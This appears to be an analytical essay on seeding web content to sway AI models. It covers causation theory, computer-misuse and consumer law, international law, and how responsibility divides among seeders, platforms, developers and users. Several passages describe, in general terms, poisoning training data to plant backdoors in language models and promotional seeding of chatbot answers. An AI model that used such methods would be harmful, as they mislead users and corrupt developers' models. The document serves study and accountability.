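People who study causation use "intervention" for a change that reveals whether one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both. If someone moves the dial at random, the reading no longer predicts storms, which shows that it does not cause them.

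The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when X happens to equal x. He writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if someone sets X to x and disturbs nothing else.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose that half of all headphones are good. Companies publish promotional articles about 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A chatbot ignores these articles and relies on reviews, which lead it to recommend 60% of the good headphones and 10% of the bad ones. Then:

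P(recommended | article) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

P(recommended | no article) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

P(recommended | do(article)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The chatbot recommends headphones with articles two and a half times as often as those without. But if someone published an article about a randomly chosen pair, the chatbot would have a 35% chance of recommending that pair, the same as without the article.

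The philosopher James Woodward lists four conditions that a change must meet to count as an intervention. For seeding, let I be the decision to publish a text, X whether the text is on the web, and Y the model's answer.

- M1: I is the only cause of X. It overrides whatever would otherwise have determined whether the text was there.
- M2: I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if the act of giving patients a pill helps them recover, whatever the pill contains.
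- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The experiments with planted markers come close to meeting all four conditions. Nobody else was going to write about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so Liu and colleagues alone determined whether text about it existed (M1). They could affect the answers only through their posts (M2). No news about the protocol prompted them to publish (M3), and hardly any other text about it existed for them to disturb (M4). Experiments that insert poison directly into a training set meet the conditions even better, because the researchers also control the rest of the data.

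A real campaign usually breaks several of the conditions. A company that pays for articles may also send products to reviewers and buy advertisements, which change what other people write (M2). It may have started the campaign because it was launching a new product, and the launch would have attracted reviews anyway (M3). The Pravda network mostly republishes other outlets' claims, so its operators are not the only cause of those claims being on the web (M1). If a government runs a campaign and also censors competing text, it breaks M4.

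Failing these conditions does not make a campaign less effective or less blameworthy. The conditions describe a clean experiment and don't depend on motive or even on human action. A harmless article about an invented gadget can therefore be an intervention in this sense, while a fraud that misleads thousands of people may be too messy to qualify. The theory shows that someone can change a model's answer without touching its weights, but it doesn't establish whether that person has tampered with the model.

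### Publishing or tampering

A defender of seeding can argue that the seeder does nothing to the model. The seeder puts text on a public page, and the developer chooses whether to crawl the page, keep it and train on it. Authors have no general duty to write text that is safe for machines to learn from. If publishing something that misleads a model were tampering, novelists, satirists and people who make honest mistakes would all be tampering.

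A critic can reply that people often tamper with a system by changing what goes into it. Someone who holds a magnet near a ship's compass interferes with the ship's navigation without opening the compass. Similarly, a seeder who designs a page to exploit how crawlers and search engines choose text uses the developer's own process to produce an answer the developer doesn't want. Novelists and people who make mistakes don't intend to do this.

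The disagreement is largely about whether the developer's choice to collect the text breaks the causal link between the seeder and the result. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed". The second person must also intend to exploit the situation the first has created, and must not be working with the first. The House of Lords relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007, ruling that a drug supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies.

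A crawler is a program, so it cannot perform such an act. An encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law* explains that the criminal law treats harm as indirect only when another human being acts in between. Someone who kills with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when a victim sets it off, has killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. So the possibility that a filter will discard a seeded page does not by itself make the seeder's harm indirect.

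But people built the crawler, chose the filters and decided to release the model. Their choices were free and deliberate. They knew that the web contains planted text but not which pages contain it, and it isn't obvious whether knowing of the general risk is enough to make their choices informed.

A recent English murder case concerned how much a person must know for their choice to be informed. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and the sedative Dalmane. At Benjamin Field's trial, the judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could count as a cause of his death if Field intended it to kill him and Farquhar did not know of that intention. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it, so Field's alleged hidden intention did not make the choice uninformed. The judges added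 that secretly giving him the sedative would have been different, because the hidden drug would have made the whisky much more dangerous.

In December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field will be retried, Maskery reports in *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

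A developer that collects a flattering article without knowing that its author hoped to influence models is unaware only of a motive, but one that collects a document with a hidden backdoor trigger doesn't know what the document will do. Thirteen seeded posts that look independent but come from one paid vendor are closer to the backdoor, because their apparent agreement is part of what makes them persuasive.

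Other parts of Hart and Honoré's rule also fit crawling badly. Developers usually set up their crawlers before a seeder publishes anything, so they are not responding to the seeded text, and they don't intend to exploit what the seeder has done. Crawling is also predictable, and courts might not treat predictable behaviour as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and the damage. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a British civil case in which a government department sent young offenders on an outing and they vandalised yachts.

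Hart and Honoré also observed that people looking for a cause pick out what is abnormal. They blame a fire on the flammable material in a room and take the oxygen for granted. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support for this principle in psychological experiments. The principle doesn't clearly favour either side here, because crawlers and promotional writing are both ordinary parts of the web.

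The case that routine crawling breaks the chain of causation is therefore weak. The case is much stronger for a person's decision about a particular source, such as when a developer's staff review an archive, learn who funds it and choose to train on it anyway.

Even if a later act breaks the chain of causation, the seeder still factually contributed to the result. Canada's Supreme Court made a similar distinction for negligence cases in October 2026. Plaxton (2026) reports in *The dustbin of history?* that the judges agreed to drop the term "legal causation". Three of them wrote that only factual causation is strictly a causal question, and that whether the connection is close enough for liability is a value judgment.

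### The air-quality case

A Chinese court has convicted people of damaging a computer system by interfering with its inputs. China's Supreme People's Court later published the decision as Guiding Case No. 104. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, summarises the facts.

The system was an air-quality monitoring station in Xi'an, which sent readings to a national centre every hour for publication online. When the station moved to a university rooftop in February 2016, one of the defendants took a key and memorised the password to its monitors. He and others then repeatedly entered without permission and stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling equipment. One evening in March, the station's reading for PM10, a type of particle pollution, fell by 41% in three hours, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%.

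In June 2017 the court sentenced five men to between 15 and 22 months in prison. It reasoned that the sampling equipment was part of the computer system and that blocking it had severely distorted the data, so the system had malfunctioned. The consequences were serious because the false readings had already gone online and into the environment ministry's rankings of 74 cities. The men had also deleted surveillance footage, but the conviction rested on the blocked equipment, not on any change to the station's software.

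The decision supports the view that feeding a system bad inputs can amount to damaging it. The legal scholars Yu and Song (2023), in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定*, think the court was wrong. They distinguish rule data, which determines how a system works, from content data, which the system processes. In the sum 2 + 3 = 5, the plus sign is a rule and the numbers are content. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the system will output 6, which is the right answer to the sum it received. The monitoring station also measured the air that reached it and processed the result as designed. Its output was wrong only as a description of the air in Xi'an, which is what its owner wanted.

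Yu and Song accept that content can damage a system if it visibly impedes the system's operation. Their example is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests until ordinary users cannot reach it. By this standard, a maze of generated pages that exhausts a crawler's resources would be closer to damage than a false article that the crawler copies without difficulty.

Their distinction between content and rules works well for retrieval, where a seeded page is only content, but less well for training, where content changes the weights and so becomes part of the rules. Whether the seeder changed a rule depends on whether "the system" means the training program, which arguably ran exactly as designed, or the model it produced. A backdoor makes it hard to define the system as the training program alone, because the finished model follows an instruction its developer never gave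 it.

The case is a weaker precedent for seeding than it may appear. The defendants broke into a restricted site, whereas most seeders post where the public is allowed to post. The court also relied on a judicial interpretation written specifically for environmental monitoring, and on laws that forbid falsifying monitoring data. Most importantly, a sensor's reading is correct only if it matches the air around it, whereas a crawler is meant to copy what people have published and works correctly even when it copies a false page. The comparison is better for an answer engine whose operator promises users accurate information, although the engine can choose from many sources and the station had only one sampler for each reading.

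### Computer-misuse laws

The main computer-misuse laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union treat getting into a computer and damaging it as separate offences.

| Law | Access | Damage or interference |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | Knowingly transmitting information or code and so intentionally causing unauthorized damage, which means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems |
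| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Making a computer do something in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised | Knowingly doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, with intent to impair its operation, its programs or the reliability of its data, or recklessly |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Intentionally accessing a system without right, by infringing a security measure | Intentionally and without right seriously hindering a system, for instance by inputting data, or deleting, damaging or altering data on it |

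The access offences rarely fit content seeding. A seeder who posts on a public website never enters the developer's computers, because the developer's crawler copies the page. A seeder who breaks into someone else's website to post the text has gained unauthorised access to that website, but not to the model.

The damage offences fit better because they don't always require access. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to show that leaving a page for a crawler to collect counts as transmitting it, and that a false answer impairs a model's "integrity". The Supreme Court made the second point harder to prove in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about access, when it described the law's definition of damage as focused on technological harms such as corrupted files. A planted backdoor resembles a corrupted file more than an exaggerated product claim does.

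The British offence is broader because it covers the reliability of data and includes recklessness. Much would depend on whether the developer had consented to the act. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who crawls the web likewise consents to ordinary pages but not to documents written to corrupt its model. The comparison is imperfect because Lennon sent his emails to a particular company's server, while a seeder may publish a page without knowing which crawlers will copy it.

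The EU directive seems hardest to apply. An answer engine that repeats a false claim is still functioning, and adding a page to the web does not delete or alter anything already on the developer's system. Flooding a crawler with so much data that it stops working would come closer to the offence. But the directive sets only a minimum, and member states can pass stricter laws.

All three laws therefore cover at most marginal cases of content seeding. They were written to protect computers and data, but a typical seeded page leaves the computer working and misleads the person who relies on the model's answer.

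### Intervention between states

International law forbids one state to intervene in the affairs of another, but it defines intervention narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over matters that a state has the right to decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. The court found that the United States had broken this rule by arming and training rebels against Nicaragua's government, but not by cutting off aid and imposing a trade embargo. Pressure can therefore be severe and deliberate without legally counting as coercion.

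Persuasion is even further from coercion. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by international lawyers of how international law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. On this view, a government that seeds its opinions into chatbots is doing what states have long done through radio and newspapers. The Pravda network would not break the rule against intervention merely by spreading falsehoods, even if a government ran it. The Chinese state media studied by Waight and colleagues are even further from breaking it, since they seem to have influenced models by accident.

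Some lawyers think that covert deception can amount to coercion. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project, argued in *"Virtual" Disenfranchisement* (2018) that Russian trolls who posed as Americans before the 2016 election had deprived voters of their freedom of choice, because voters could not fairly evaluate the information without knowing where it came from. The argument is stronger for chatbots, because a chatbot may give a government's message in its own words with no apparent author, while a social media post at least has one.

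A deceived voter can still choose, so it is hard to call the deception coercion. If hiding a message's source were enough for coercion, much ordinary covert propaganda would be unlawful intervention. Jens David Ohlin, in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (2017), concluded that the rule against intervention fits election interference poorly. He preferred to treat such interference as a violation of a people's right to self-determination, which does not require coercion.

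Germany takes a position between these views. In a 2021 paper on international law in cyberspace, its government accepted that disinformation could be comparable to coercion if it deliberately incited riots or civil strife that seriously disrupted an election. This test depends on the scale and effects of a campaign as well as its methods.

Covert seeding could meet the coercion requirement in an extreme case. Suppose a government planted false information about polling places, so that chatbots sent many voters to the wrong address on election day. The campaign would have stopped people from voting instead of persuading them to vote differently. Investigators would still have to show that the government was behind it. Campaigns that only promote a government's view of a war or an election are unlikely to qualify, particularly when there is so little evidence that they have changed many answers.

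### Features that make seeding more like intervention

No single definition settles every case, so the details of a campaign matter. In *The Influence of War; The War for Influence* (2018), the international lawyer Duncan Hollis suggested comparing influence operations by their transparency, deception, purpose, scale and effects. For content seeding, four features seem especially useful.

The case for counting publication as intervention is strongest when the publisher evades filters. The argument that a developer chose to collect a text is persuasive only if the developer was free to refuse it. Developers use filters to refuse certain texts in advance. Someone who disguises a text to get it past a filter is undermining the developer's choice, so they can't use that choice as an excuse. The same is true of a vendor who opens new accounts after a platform has banned its old ones.

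Concealment matters most when it hides something that would change how much weight the text deserves. An anonymous blogger who gives sound reasons hides little of importance. A company that writes eight fake expert reviews of its own wristband makes one opinion look like eight. Clock Tower X's sites, which name their client only in a notice at the bottom, fall between these two cases.

Targeting also makes seeding look more like tampering, because it shows that the seeder had an AI system in mind and not just human readers. The clearest example is a document that pairs a secret trigger with gibberish. It communicates nothing to a human reader, so it is hard to defend as speech that a developer happened to collect. But targeting alone proves little, since people can also write accurate and useful pages for answer engines.

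Falsity makes the harm worse and is often the easiest feature to prove, but it does not distinguish manipulation from honest mistakes. Even a deliberate falsehood can be fairly open. The BBC reporter, for example, put his own name on the hot-dog page and soon explained publicly what he had done.

The hardest cases involve companies that keep rewriting a page until an engine cites it. A company that adds evidence and makes the page clearer is giving the engine what its designers wanted it to find. But if the changes only make a weak claim look more authoritative, the company is exploiting the difference between what the engine measures and what its designers wanted it to measure. The same rewriting program can do both, so whether the company has tampered with the engine depends on how the page changed.

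## How responsibility divides among seeder, platform, developer and user

A seeder rarely produces a false answer alone. A platform carries the text, a developer or operator lets a model use it, and a user may believe the result. Each can be responsible in a different sense. Those who contributed to the harm are causally responsible, and those who deserve criticism for it are to blame. Someone who deserves no blame can still have a duty to prevent or repair harm.

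In the Dark Sourcery fraud, scammers put false customer-service numbers on government and university websites, and chatbots passed them on. A university that unknowingly hosted one of the scammers' PDFs contributed to the fraud but deserves little blame. Once someone reports the file, the university has a duty to delete it. The scammers deserve most of the blame, but the chatbot's operator is the one who can block the number from its answers.

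### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. He thought that putting all the blame on whoever is in charge, or on the organisation as a whole, distorts responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

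People in large organisations often say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone who could have taken their place, and then nobody is responsible. A GEO firm uses the same excuse when it says a rival would have taken the contract, as does a developer when it says all its competitors train on the same web pages. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. A developer therefore can't escape blame just because it hadn't heard of a particular seeded page.

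AI adds more parties, and each can see only part of what the others do. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while business users know their own plans but not those weaknesses. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" for companies' limited view beyond their contractual partners. Seeders usually have no contract with the developer, so they are beyond its horizon from the start.

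Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that theorists have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. Thompson agrees that investigators can usually find more individuals responsible than organisations admit, but accepts that the harm may still exceed what those individuals could fairly answer for. He therefore suggests appointing people to find and fix weaknesses in an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. A developer could give a named team this job for its training data and search sources. Thompson would want the team to be independent as well as knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know a company best usually depend on it.

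### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) raised a different worry, that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

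Matthias wrote that the programmer of a learning machine hands part of the control to its environment. The environments in his examples, such as the surface of Mars or the traffic in an office block, have no aims. But a language model's environment includes people who are trying to change what it learns. Some of the control a developer gives up therefore goes to seeders, who can deserve blame for how they use it. A responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, is more plausible when a model's error comes from thousands of ordinary pages that nobody wrote with a model in mind.

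In reply to Matthias, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, while Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Danaher's argument is hard to extend to deliberate seeding, where a gap would protect people who deceive others.

Simpson and Müller accept that gaps exist but do not find them new or troubling. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that people have not yet agreed on what precautions are reasonable for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle the matter alone. They also argue that a manager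 who knowingly releases an unpredictable system can be to blame for what it does. This answers much of Matthias's worry about seeding, because developers know that the web contains planted text even if they don't know where it is.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an explanation, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this being answerable, and it also applies to people who contributed only slightly to a harm. When an AI system causes harm, many people are therefore answerable, and it is impractical to hold all of them to account but unfair to pick out a few.

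Kiener's account fits most seeding better than Matthias's. The client, the GEO firm, the platform and the developer may all have contributed to a false recommendation, and all can explain what they did. Singling out a few of them is less unfair than in Kiener's examples of faultless engineers, because some contributors to a seeding campaign meant to deceive.

### Measuring a contribution

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for how much responsibility each contributor has. If an agent is a cause of an outcome, the agent's degree of responsibility is:

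1 / (1 + k)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this agent. An agent who is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more could change the result, so each has degree 1/6.

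Suppose, in a simplified version of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, that a backdoor works if a model trains on at least 250 seeded documents. A single seeder who supplies exactly 250 has a degree of responsibility of 1. If ten seeders supply 50 each, the model trains on 500. Five of the others would have to drop out, leaving 250, before the backdoor depended on each remaining seeder. Each of the ten therefore has a degree of 1/6.

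The developer has degree 1 in both cases, since the backdoor would have failed if the developer had left the documents out. If every document was on the same platform, the platform also has degree 1. Each degree measures how close that party came to being decisive, so the degrees do not add up to 1.

The formula is based on the number of people, regardless of how much each one did. Suppose a firm supplies 250 documents and five hobbyists supply 50 each. The firm becomes decisive if one hobbyist drops out, and a hobbyist becomes decisive if the firm drops out, so all six have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest a weighted version. It divides an agent's weight by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other contributions that would have to change for the agent to become decisive. If each document has a weight of 1, the firm's degree is 250 / (250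 + 50), or 5/6, and each hobbyist's is 50 / (50 + 250), or 1/6.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead uses the Shapley value, a method for dividing a total among people who produce something together. The backdoor needs the developer and at least five seeders. If the developer and the ten equal seeders arrive in random order, each one's share is the chance that their arrival completes the required group. The developer's share is 6/11 and each seeder's is 1/22.

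On this measure, the developer is twelve times as responsible as any of the people who planted the backdoor. That may fairly describe how much difference each party could have made, but it would be an absurd verdict on who behaved worst. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the original measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the measure can't settle who is to blame, because a developer that failed to catch a backdoor and a lone seeder who wrote it both have a degree of responsibility of 1.

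### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, using what the agent believed before acting. For each situation the agent considered possible, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility by the situation's probability, then add up the results. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The person who fires the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

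Suppose that one of the ten seeders doesn't know how many others are taking part. She thinks it equally likely that she is alone, that four others are each posting 50 documents, or that nine others are. If she is alone, the backdoor fails and her degree of responsibility is 0. With four others, the total is exactly 250 and her degree is 1. With nine others, it is 1/6. Her degree of blame is therefore:

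(0 + 1 + 1/6) / 3 ≈ 0.39

This is more than twice her actual degree of responsibility of 1/6, because she accepted a one-in-three chance of being decisive.

How much blame the developer bears depends largely on whether we judge it by what it believed or by what it should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. A doctor who had never heard of the side effects is blameless judged by their own beliefs, but may bear a lot of blame judged by what they should have believed if the medical literature describes the side effects well. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could get content into large training sets, so a developer can no longer reasonably treat the risk as unknown.

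Even this measure leaves out much of what matters morally. If a developer should have seen a 1% chance that its data contained a working backdoor, its degree of blame is 0.01, whether a check would have cost ten dollars or ten million. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken. A seeder who wants to cause harm therefore gets the same score as someone who regrets an equal risk of causing it.

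### Grounds for blame and duty

In a discussion of risks that arise when businesses use AI systems, Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. For seeding, intention matters at least as much, because some contributors want the model to be wrong.

Intent is the strongest reason for blame, especially intent to deceive. Knowledge matters too, so a platform that knowingly sells space for fake reviews is to blame even if it only wanted the fee. If a party didn't know about the harm but could have foreseen it, blame depends on whether it took reasonable care.

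Each party's blame and duties are limited to what it can control, because nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A seeder controls whether the text exists, a platform whether it stays online, and a developer or operator whether the model uses it. Benefit is weaker evidence of fault, since people can innocently profit from something harmful, but it is a better reason to make someone pay for precautions or repairs. It is fair for a developer that earns money from a model trained on other people's pages to pay for checking them.

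The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Liars can always avoid the harm at no cost by staying silent, but the most determined won't. Among everyone else, the developer or operator can often avoid it at the lowest cost, because one check can protect millions of users. But a platform may be better placed to notice that thirteen accounts belong to the same person. This argument is about who should take precautions, and it doesn't imply that a developer, operator or platform is as blameworthy as the liar.

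### Four cases

A company that pays a GEO firm to publish fake expert reviews of a wristband intends to deceive buyers, knows the reviews are false and profits from the sales. The firm also knows this and profits, so following the client's orders is no excuse. A website that sells space for the reviews shares the blame if it knows they are fake or avoids finding out. A forum whose moderators were tricked by the firm deserves little or no blame. The operator is more to blame if it ignores reports of the fake reviews. To repair the harm, the company should withdraw the reviews and compensate buyers, but the operator has to correct the answers, and only the developer can deal with anything the model has learned.

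A state broadcaster can slant a model's answers without ever having thought about AI. Li and colleagues, who collected 118 million state-media articles from 136 countries, note that governments aim this material at many different audiences. A broadcaster deserves blame if it misleads its own audience, as does a government if it censors its critics, but neither deserves much blame for a model's slant if it had no reason to expect one. Governments can foresee the effect now that Waight and colleagues have published evidence of it, but that doesn't mean they intend it. It would also be unreasonable to ask an independent public broadcaster to stop publishing because developers copy its articles.

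In this case the duty to prevent harm falls mainly on developers. In February 2024, VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of pro-Russian propaganda sites, so developers have known for years that such material is on the web. Bergmanis and colleagues filtered Russian text especially strictly because Russian censorship had left it one-sided. Their company, Tilde, is far smaller than the leading AI companies, so lack of resources is a poor excuse for those companies to do nothing. Blocking all state media would remove too much of the text available in small languages, but developers could compare a model's answers in different languages, as Waight and colleagues did, and warn users where the answers are slanted.

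An artist who uses Nightshade intends to damage models, which would normally count heavily against them. But if the artist openly refuses crawlers, most of the responsibility shifts to a developer that takes the pictures anyway. The artist has less of an excuse if they upload altered pictures to a collection that invites developers to use it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a small research group downloads a public collection without knowing that the compiler ignored artists' refusals. The compiler deserves more blame than the group, but the artist can also foresee that innocent people may be harmed.

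Someone who makes an honest mistake on a web page may be the only cause of a false answer, particularly if no other page covers the subject. Their degree of responsibility could then be 1 and their degree of blame close to 0. How much care they owed depends on the subject, so the author of a page about drug doses should check more carefully than someone reviewing a film. Like Kiener's lorry driver, the author still has something to answer for, and should correct the page once they learn of the error, which usually takes a few minutes. If they refuse, they can no longer call the error an honest mistake. They cannot change what a model has already learned, so the operator should provide a way to report errors and act on reports.

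### Chilled authors and excused deceivers

Blaming seeders could discourage ordinary publishing. A patient who writes an honest but angry account of a drug can't control how a chatbot will summarise it. If authors could be blamed for the summary, cautious ones would write less, leaving more of the web to companies with lawyers and people who don't care about blame. A drug maker could also try to silence the patient by accusing them of poisoning AI models.

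Authors shouldn't be blamed just because a model has used their text. Blame should require more, such as a deliberate falsehood, a fake identity or a hidden payment that would change how much weight readers gave the text. The patient has done none of these things, while the company with eight fake experts has done at least two. Accusers should also have to produce evidence of the deception itself, because a change in a chatbot's answers doesn't show what an author intended. Even then, investigators can make mistakes and governments can call unwelcome opinions poison, so punishment requires special care, but people can still criticise paid deception.

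Blaming developers doesn't have to let deceivers off, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people must share out. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". A bank deserves criticism for leaving its vault open, but that doesn't reduce the blame the robber deserves for emptying it. If the public treats every false answer as a failure of the chatbot, however, a GEO firm can present itself as merely having found a weakness.

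Compensation is different, because a victim should not receive the full amount from each party. If victims always collect from the developer, which is easy to find and can afford to pay, seeders may have little to fear. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping records that help identify seeders and by trying to recover the money from them.

### What to expect of users

Few people blame the user. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Of those surveyed, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and only 3% customers. The question was about inaccurate information in general, and opinion can't settle what is fair, but there are good reasons to place little blame on users. They can't see who paid for an article or whether several reviews have the same author, and chatbots often repeat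 seeded claims without expressing doubt.

A court rejected Google's argument that users must make sure that what they read is true, according to the Prindle Institute (2026). An operator that sells the convenience of a direct answer can't reasonably expect people to repeat the research each time. Even a careful prompt can't guarantee a true answer, according to *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), which warns that people may work on their prompts when they would do better to learn about the subject.

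Users can take precautions when a mistake could do serious harm. Before giving card details to an airline over the phone, they can check the phone number on the airline's own website. Before making a medical or legal decision, they can open the pages the AI cites and look for a source that the author of the claim doesn't control. These checks take a few minutes, whereas exposing a network of fake reviewers may take a professional investigator weeks. Someone who skips an easy check may bear some responsibility for their own loss, but this doesn't reduce the blame on whoever deceived them.

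People who use AI answers in their work owe more care because others rely on that work. A journalist who publishes an unchecked answer also puts the claim back on the web, where other models can find it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* adds that hospitals, universities and newsrooms are responsible for how they use these tools. A hospital that lets staff act on AI answers without a system for verifying them shares responsibility for the resulting errors, and it can't fairly leave all the checking to an overworked nurse.

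## What the law and platform rules require of seeders

The main laws that apply to seeders don't prohibit writing for AI models in itself. Bavaria's economics ministry even encourages it. The ministry's *Generative Engine Optimization (GEO)* (2026) explains to shops how to present information so that AI search systems understand it correctly and use it as a source. Seeders get into legal trouble for related conduct, such as lying to customers, hiding a payment or secretly working for a foreign government. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before chatbots existed, so in each case it matters whether someone must prove that the text changed a model's answers, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

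### False advertising and hidden promotion

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertiser meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist, and banned companies from passing off websites they control as independent sources of reviews. Knowing violations can cost more than $50,000 each. The fake expert reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband would be an obvious target for these rules if someone had written them for American shoppers.

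The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, whether or not they changed anybody's decision, including paying for promotion in editorial content without disclosing it, posing as a consumer, and commissioning false reviews. The UK has a similar list in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also bans offering traders a fake-review service. A GEO firm that sells fake reviews is therefore itself breaking the law, and the regulator can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

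None of these rules requires proof that a chatbot repeated the claim. But they assume that advertising reaches consumers, and a regulator may struggle to show this for a page that hardly anyone except crawlers has read. A chatbot's answers could then be the best evidence that the claim reached them.

Competitors who sue have more to prove. Under the Lanham Act, an American company can sue a rival over false advertising, but the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the suing company's losses must flow directly from the deception. If customers saw the false claim only in a chatbot's answers, the company would have to show that the rival's pages changed those answers and that the answers cost it sales.

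### China's penalties

China has gone furthest in applying such rules to GEO. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, written by advertising lawyers soon after the March 2026 broadcast about the Apollo-9, explains that most authorities and commentators thought existing law already covered the practice. China's Advertising Law forbids misleading claims and requires advertisers to make their advertisements recognizable as advertising. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law deals with fabricated transactions and reputations. The lawyers expected the broadcast to lead to enforcement because the same programme's exposure of abuses in targeted advertising had done so a decade earlier.

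By 10 October, market regulators had fined three GEO companies, as Xiao (肖, 2026) reports in *给AI植入广告涉及不正当竞争，GEO监管处罚已达3起*.

| Regulator | Announced in 2026 | What the company invented | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang district, Beijing | June | Its own score of 99.6, market share of 49% and renewal rate of 99% | 50,000 yuan |
| Yuexiu district, Guangzhou | 4 September | 187 cases, a satisfaction score of 9.6 and other figures for two law firms | 120,000 yuan |
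| Shenzhen | 23 September | Industry ratings, posted on several social platforms | 50,000 yuan |

The Guangzhou company had mass-produced articles ranking, for example, the "Top 5" law firms for criminal cases in the city in 2026. People who have just been arrested, and their relatives, can't easily check whether a lawyer really handled 187 cases. In Shenzhen, the regulator also objected that the company had used a "GEO analysis system" to probe chatbots and find out what they tended to cite. But it based the fine on false publicity. Probing a chatbot would be hard to punish by itself, since researchers do the same.

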